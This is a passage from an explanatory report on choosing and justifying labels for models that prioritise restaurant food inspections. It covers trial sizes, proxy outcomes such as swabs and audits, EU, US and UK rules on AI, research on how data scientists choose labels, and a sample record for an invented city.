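| 50% | 50,000 | 8 years |
| 20% | 375,000 | 58 years |
| 10% | 1.6 million | About 240 years |
| 5% | 6.5 million | About 1,000 years |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that outbreaks occur independently. The department will need larger numbers if it randomises inspectors or districts instead of individual restaurants.

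Reordering inspections is unlikely to cut outbreaks by even 5%. A high-risk restaurant in Chicago should be inspected about every six months, and a week is about 4% of that interval. If an inspection removes half of a hazard, arriving a week earlier would cut outbreaks by about 2%. Detecting that reduction would take around 41 million restaurant-years per arm.

If the same inspectors serve both arms, every visit that the model brings forward delays a visit to a restaurant on the usual schedule. Outbreaks could then rise in the usual-schedule arm as they fall in the model's arm, and the trial would show a benefit even though the city as a whole had gained nothing. Each arm therefore needs its own fixed share of inspectors' hours.

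### Cheaper trials

A trial can be much smaller if its outcome is more common. The table applies the same kind of calculation to a 20% fall in two other outcomes, using invented starting rates.

| Outcome | Usual schedule | Model's schedule | Kitchens per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory finds a pathogen on a swabbed surface | 20% | 16% | About 1,450 |
| Independent auditor finds a serious hazard | 30% | 24% | About 860 |

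Kannan and colleagues note that laboratory tests of this kind give much more detailed information about food safety risks. Swab results also do not depend on how strict an inspector is. The department should take swabs on random dates, because a kitchen swabbed right after an inspection will look cleaner than it usually is. However, swabs can miss brief hazards, such as a cook who comes to work with norovirus.

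Auditors can also check temperatures and hand-washing. They should visit a random sample of restaurants, including some with low scores, without knowing the score or the trial arm. Their results would also help explain a rise in the ordinary citation rate. If auditors find hazards in 20% of all kitchens both before and after the model's launch, the kitchens have not got worse. Regular inspectors could make some random visits too. If their citation rate rises on those visits as well, they have probably become stricter, because the model did not choose the restaurants. The auditors also need regular joint visits, or a change in their standards could look like a change in the kitchens.

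Neither swabs nor audits measure illness. Fewer contaminated surfaces would be good evidence of safer kitchens, but the department would still have to assume how many illnesses that prevents. Swabs and audits also cannot detect the tiny effect of arriving a week earlier. They are better suited to measuring what a visit achieves compared with no visit. A department that cannot finish its list could randomly choose which restaurants with middling scores to visit, then swab both the visited and unvisited ones three months later. This would measure the share of the hazard that a visit removes, which the department needs to know before it can judge how useful any ranking is.

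Departments would have to pool their restaurants to use outbreaks as the outcome. A two-year trial designed to detect a 20% fall in outbreaks would need 375,000 restaurants, about 29 times as many as Tennessee had. It would have to record about 636 outbreaks, while all the places that took part in federal surveillance reported only 800 in 2017–2019.

The trial would need fewer restaurants if cities detected more of their outbreaks. Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg found that agencies with a central complaint database reported about twice as many outbreaks as those without one. If every city in the trial set one up beforehand and its reported outbreaks doubled, the trial would need half as many restaurants. The trial should randomise restaurants within each city, so that both arms share the same food code, laboratory and complaint line. Randomising whole cities would be a mistake, because they differ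 so much in how many outbreaks they detect.

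## Recording and justifying the choice of label

Few departments will run a trial large enough to show that their model prevents illness, so most will have to defend their choice of label on weaker evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires part of that defence in writing, though probably not from a department that only uses its model to decide which food inspections to do first.

### What the AI Act asks about data

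The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk", and Article 10 covers the data used to develop them. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, developers must formulate assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". This comes close to requiring them to explain a proxy label. Other duties in the article also affect labels.

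| Subject of the duty | What a restaurant model's developer would have to consider |
|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Which visits were routine and which followed a complaint |
| Labeling and cleaning | Which violations make a visit positive |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Whether a clean report means a safe kitchen |
| Suitability of the data | Whether citations are good enough for the model's purpose |
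| Possible biases, especially where outputs affect later inputs | Strict inspectors, and a ranking that decides which restaurants get new records |
| Gaps in the data | Restaurants without a visit, and hazards such as sick staff that inspectors rarely cite |

The duty on bias covers both discrimination and effects on people's health and safety. A developer would therefore have to consider diners in districts where inspectors rarely cite violations, as well as restaurant owners who are inspected too often.

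How much a developer must do under Article 10 depends on the system's purpose, which the developer defines. A developer who promises only to find violations would mainly have to deal with inspectors' errors, while one who promises to reduce illness would also have to explain why citations are suitable data for that purpose. But the article does not explicitly require a test against illness or any other outside measure, so a developer could state a false assumption in good faith without anyone noticing.

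### Whether an inspection model is high-risk

A model that sets the order of food inspections is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, but the list does not include restaurant inspection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list as exhaustive.

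The closest entry is law enforcement, which includes systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime. The Commission excludes administrative work from this area. Its example, which is very close to restaurant inspection, is a system that customs officers use to flag goods that could break the rules on food safety, plant health or product safety. Such a system generally falls outside the law-enforcement entries because its purpose is to find non-compliance, not to detect or prosecute crimes.

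Some food authorities can also prosecute. The Commission would treat only the systems such an authority uses for that part of its work as law enforcement. A country cannot settle the matter by calling an offence administrative, because the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty also count. A model that helped investigators choose which owners to pursue for serious food crimes could therefore be high-risk, even if an almost identical model for routine visits was not.

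Many cafés belong to sole traders, whom the Commission counts as natural persons. Even so, a risk score based only on a café's past inspections and licences does not seem to evaluate its owner. In an example about credit scores, the Commission concludes that a system does not evaluate a person if it uses only data about an unincorporated business, and these records seem to be data of that kind.

The Commission published these guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for consultation. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Commission has adopted a final version.

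If a model counts as high-risk, its developer has more time to comply than the original Act allowed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

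The same regulation may help departments whose models are not high-risk, because it also gives them a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A department could use such data to check whether restaurants with owners from one ethnic group get higher scores than the conditions in their kitchens justify.

### Federal guidance in the United States

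In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit and whether the data are appropriate. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the memorandum is still in force unchanged.

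These requirements could apply to a federal inspectorate such as OSHA if it used a model to choose which workplaces to inspect. They do not bind cities and counties, which carry out most restaurant inspections. Unless state or local rules required an explanation, a city like Chicago could decide for itself whether to explain its choice of label.

### What the UK published about its hygiene model

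The UK government has a standard form on which public bodies describe their algorithms. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* is a completed form for a model meant to help local authorities with a backlog of new food businesses after the pandemic. The model predicted the hygiene rating, from 0 to 5, that a business would get at its first inspection, and whether the business would comply with the rules. It used about 120 pieces of information from past ratings, the 2011 census and a commercial mapping service.

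The form clearly identifies the label but gives no evidence that it is accurate. The Food Standards Agency describes the inspection database as "a true record" because local authorities collect and update the data themselves. This supports trusting that the database matches what inspectors reported, but it does not show that two inspectors would have given a business the same rating.

The agency lists four risks: misuse of personal information, bias in the model, inspectors being influenced by the predicted rating, and users trusting the system too much or too little. It does not list inspectors' errors in the training data. It warns in the form that a lasting backlog could reduce consumer protection, but does not mention illness.

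According to the form, local authorities previously chose businesses by considering whether they served vulnerable groups, what food they handled and how, how widely they distributed it, their owners' history and their premises. The label doesn't account for vulnerable customers or wide distribution, so the old method may have been closer to the target outcome, even if it was slow and inconsistent. The agency told officers to combine the predictions with their own knowledge, which could have restored some of what the label left out.

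The form is part of the problem. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2022), the first published version, includes the government's instructions for each answer. These instructions cover the tool's purpose, the type of model, the sources of data and the original reason for collecting the data. None of them covers how well the predicted quantity measures what the agency wants to change.

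According to *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024), a blog post based on replies to freedom-of-information requests, the agency dropped the tool after a £100,000 trial with 15 local authorities. Many councils had found their own ways to clear the backlog, and the agency was concerned that data on demographics and types of food could bias the tool against some businesses. The inputs included residents' countries of birth and, apparently, whether a business served Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian food. The official form mentions demographics but not cuisine.

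A new version of the form appeared in February 2024, about two years after the trial, but it still described the tool as entering a testing phase. Readers would not have learned from it that the agency had abandoned the tool, or why.

### How data scientists choose labels

Official forms describe a label after somebody has chosen it. To find out how people choose, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists for *Measurement as Bricolage*, eight in education and seven in health care. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, and none is described as working on inspections. But like a health department, the interviewees wanted to predict something that their data did not record.

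Textbooks on measurement advise researchers to define a concept before collecting data on it, but the interviewees usually started with the data they had and adjusted the label until it seemed good enough. Guerdan and colleagues call this "bricolage", or making do with the materials at hand, and identify five ways of doing it.

| Method | Example from the interviews | Restaurant equivalent |
|---|---|---|
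| Piggybacking: reuse an earlier project's label | College grades above 3.0, because other admissions models had used this target | A city copies Chicago's critical-violation label |
| Composing: combine several outcomes | Grades below what test scores predict, as a sign of poor work ethic | Boston adds up points for different violations |
| Swapping: change to another outcome | Kidney function instead of heart disease, which was hard to predict | A department gives up on outbreaks and predicts citations |
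| Bridging: use a cheap measure and check it against a trusted one | Performance in an early lesson, checked against reading tests | A department checks citations against laboratory swabs |
| Refining: adjust the definition | A data scientist and a vet revised the definition of an animal disease 20 to 30 times | A department removes toilet facilities from its label |

Bridging is the only one of the five that includes a check against a better measure. The other four can also improve a label, but they can make it easier to predict without making it more useful. The interviewee who replaced heart disease with kidney function as the label had used closely related blood measurements as inputs, so the model was partly predicting its own inputs.

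The interviewees weighed validity against accuracy, simplicity, cost and how easily a label would transfer to other places. They were often stricter about accuracy than about validity. One would not proceed with a project unless the area under the curve reached 0.7, while several accepted a less valid label because it was simpler or cheaper. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy, unlike validity, can be summarised in one number.

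That habit would lead teams to choose citations over illness as the label in almost any restaurant project. The New York State model of citations would easily pass the 0.7 test, while a model trained on a city's few outbreaks might well fail it, even though its label would be closer to the harm.

One interviewee did stop a project because of its label. The model accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease, but doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already seemed ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. This problem, a case of selective labels, did not show up in the accuracy figures, and the data scientist found it only by asking who had been tested.

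Guerdan and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for each criterion before choosing a label, so that teams don't lower their standards as a project goes on. They advise against forcing teams to fix the label in advance, because people often discover a label's faults only by working with the data. A department could, for example, rule out any label on which pairs of inspectors have a kappa below 0.5 and still be free to try several labels.

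*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) proposes questions for teams to discuss and answer in writing. The questions cover whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. A team building a restaurant model would have to ask whether the department should be predicting citations at all before asking how many inspections it had on record.

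Whether a label is justified depends partly on what the agency would do without a model, such as following fixed rules or relying on officials' judgement. Liu and colleagues call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual". An imperfect label may be worth using if the existing order of visits is worse. According to the UK form, the Food Standards Agency considered no non-algorithmic alternatives.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a vendor's performance figures may not apply to the agency that buys the model, because the vendor usually developed the model on different people or in a different setting. A department that buys a restaurant model should therefore measure the label's errors with its own inspectors.

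### A record for an invented city

The one-page record below is for Larkhaven, an invented city with 4,000 restaurants and 14 inspectors. All the numbers are made up.

| Entry | Larkhaven's answer |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find serious hazards sooner. The city will not claim that the model reduces illness. |
| Use | The score orders routine visits within each inspector's own list. Every restaurant still gets one visit a year, and inspectors do not see the scores. |
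| Alternative | Visit the restaurants that have waited longest. |
| Label and coding | Positive if the inspector cites any of five items: cold food too warm, hot food too cool, poor hand-washing, a sink without soap or towels, or dirty food-contact surfaces. Faults that staff correct during the visit count. |
| Training data | 11,000 routine visits from 2023 to 2025, of which 18% were positive. Complaint visits are excluded. |
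| Known errors | On 200 joint visits, both inspectors cited 24 restaurants, only one cited 26, and neither cited 150 (kappa 0.57). Inspectors' citation rates range from 9% to 31%. The label misses most sick staff and overnight cooling. |
| Evidence of a link with harm | Swabs at 400 randomly chosen restaurants found contamination at 26% of those with a positive last visit and 12% of the others. The city's 19 reported outbreaks in five years are too few to test a link with illness. |
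| Groups at risk | Diners in areas where inspectors rarely cite. Owners of Asian restaurants, which the same inspectors cite on 24% of visits, against 17% for other restaurants. The cause is unknown. |
| Checks after launch | One routine visit in ten is random. Inspectors make 100 joint visits a year. Each year, outside auditors who do not know the scores examine 150 restaurants from the top fifth of inspectors' lists and 150 from the rest. |
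| Finding that ends its use | The auditors find serious hazards less than 10 percentage points more often in the top fifth than in the rest. The head of inspections must then return to the alternative within 30 days. |
| Expiry | The city suspends the model if the food code changes any of the five items, until staff have checked the label again. |

The last check deserves the most thought before launch, because a badly chosen threshold could lead Larkhaven to drop a good model or keep a useless one. Larkhaven expects auditors to find serious hazards at 45% of restaurants in the top fifth and 25% of the rest. If that is right, the measured gap would fall below 10 points by chance about 3% of the time. If the score is worthless and both groups have hazards at 29% of restaurants, the measured gap would still reach 10 points or more by chance about 3% of the time.

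Swabs might seem a better basis for this decision because contamination is closer to illness. But they would work badly here. Suppose inspectors cite 40% of restaurants in the top fifth and 12.5% of the rest, and contamination depends only on whether a restaurant has a citation. The expected contamination rates are then

top fifth: 0.40 × 26% + 0.60 × 12% ≈ 18%

the rest: 0.125 × 26% + 0.875 × 12% ≈ 14%

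Contamination is more than twice as common at cited restaurants, but only about 1.3 times as common at restaurants with high scores, because many of those have no citation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this smaller difference, the city would need to swab about 1,300 restaurants in each group, and the top fifth by score contains only 800. The result of an ending rule based on 400 swabs a year would therefore depend mostly on chance.

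The auditors' findings match the stated aim of detecting hazards. If Larkhaven's mayor later announced that the model prevents food poisoning, the record would not support that claim. The city would need to record the new aim and provide much stronger evidence that the findings are linked to harm.
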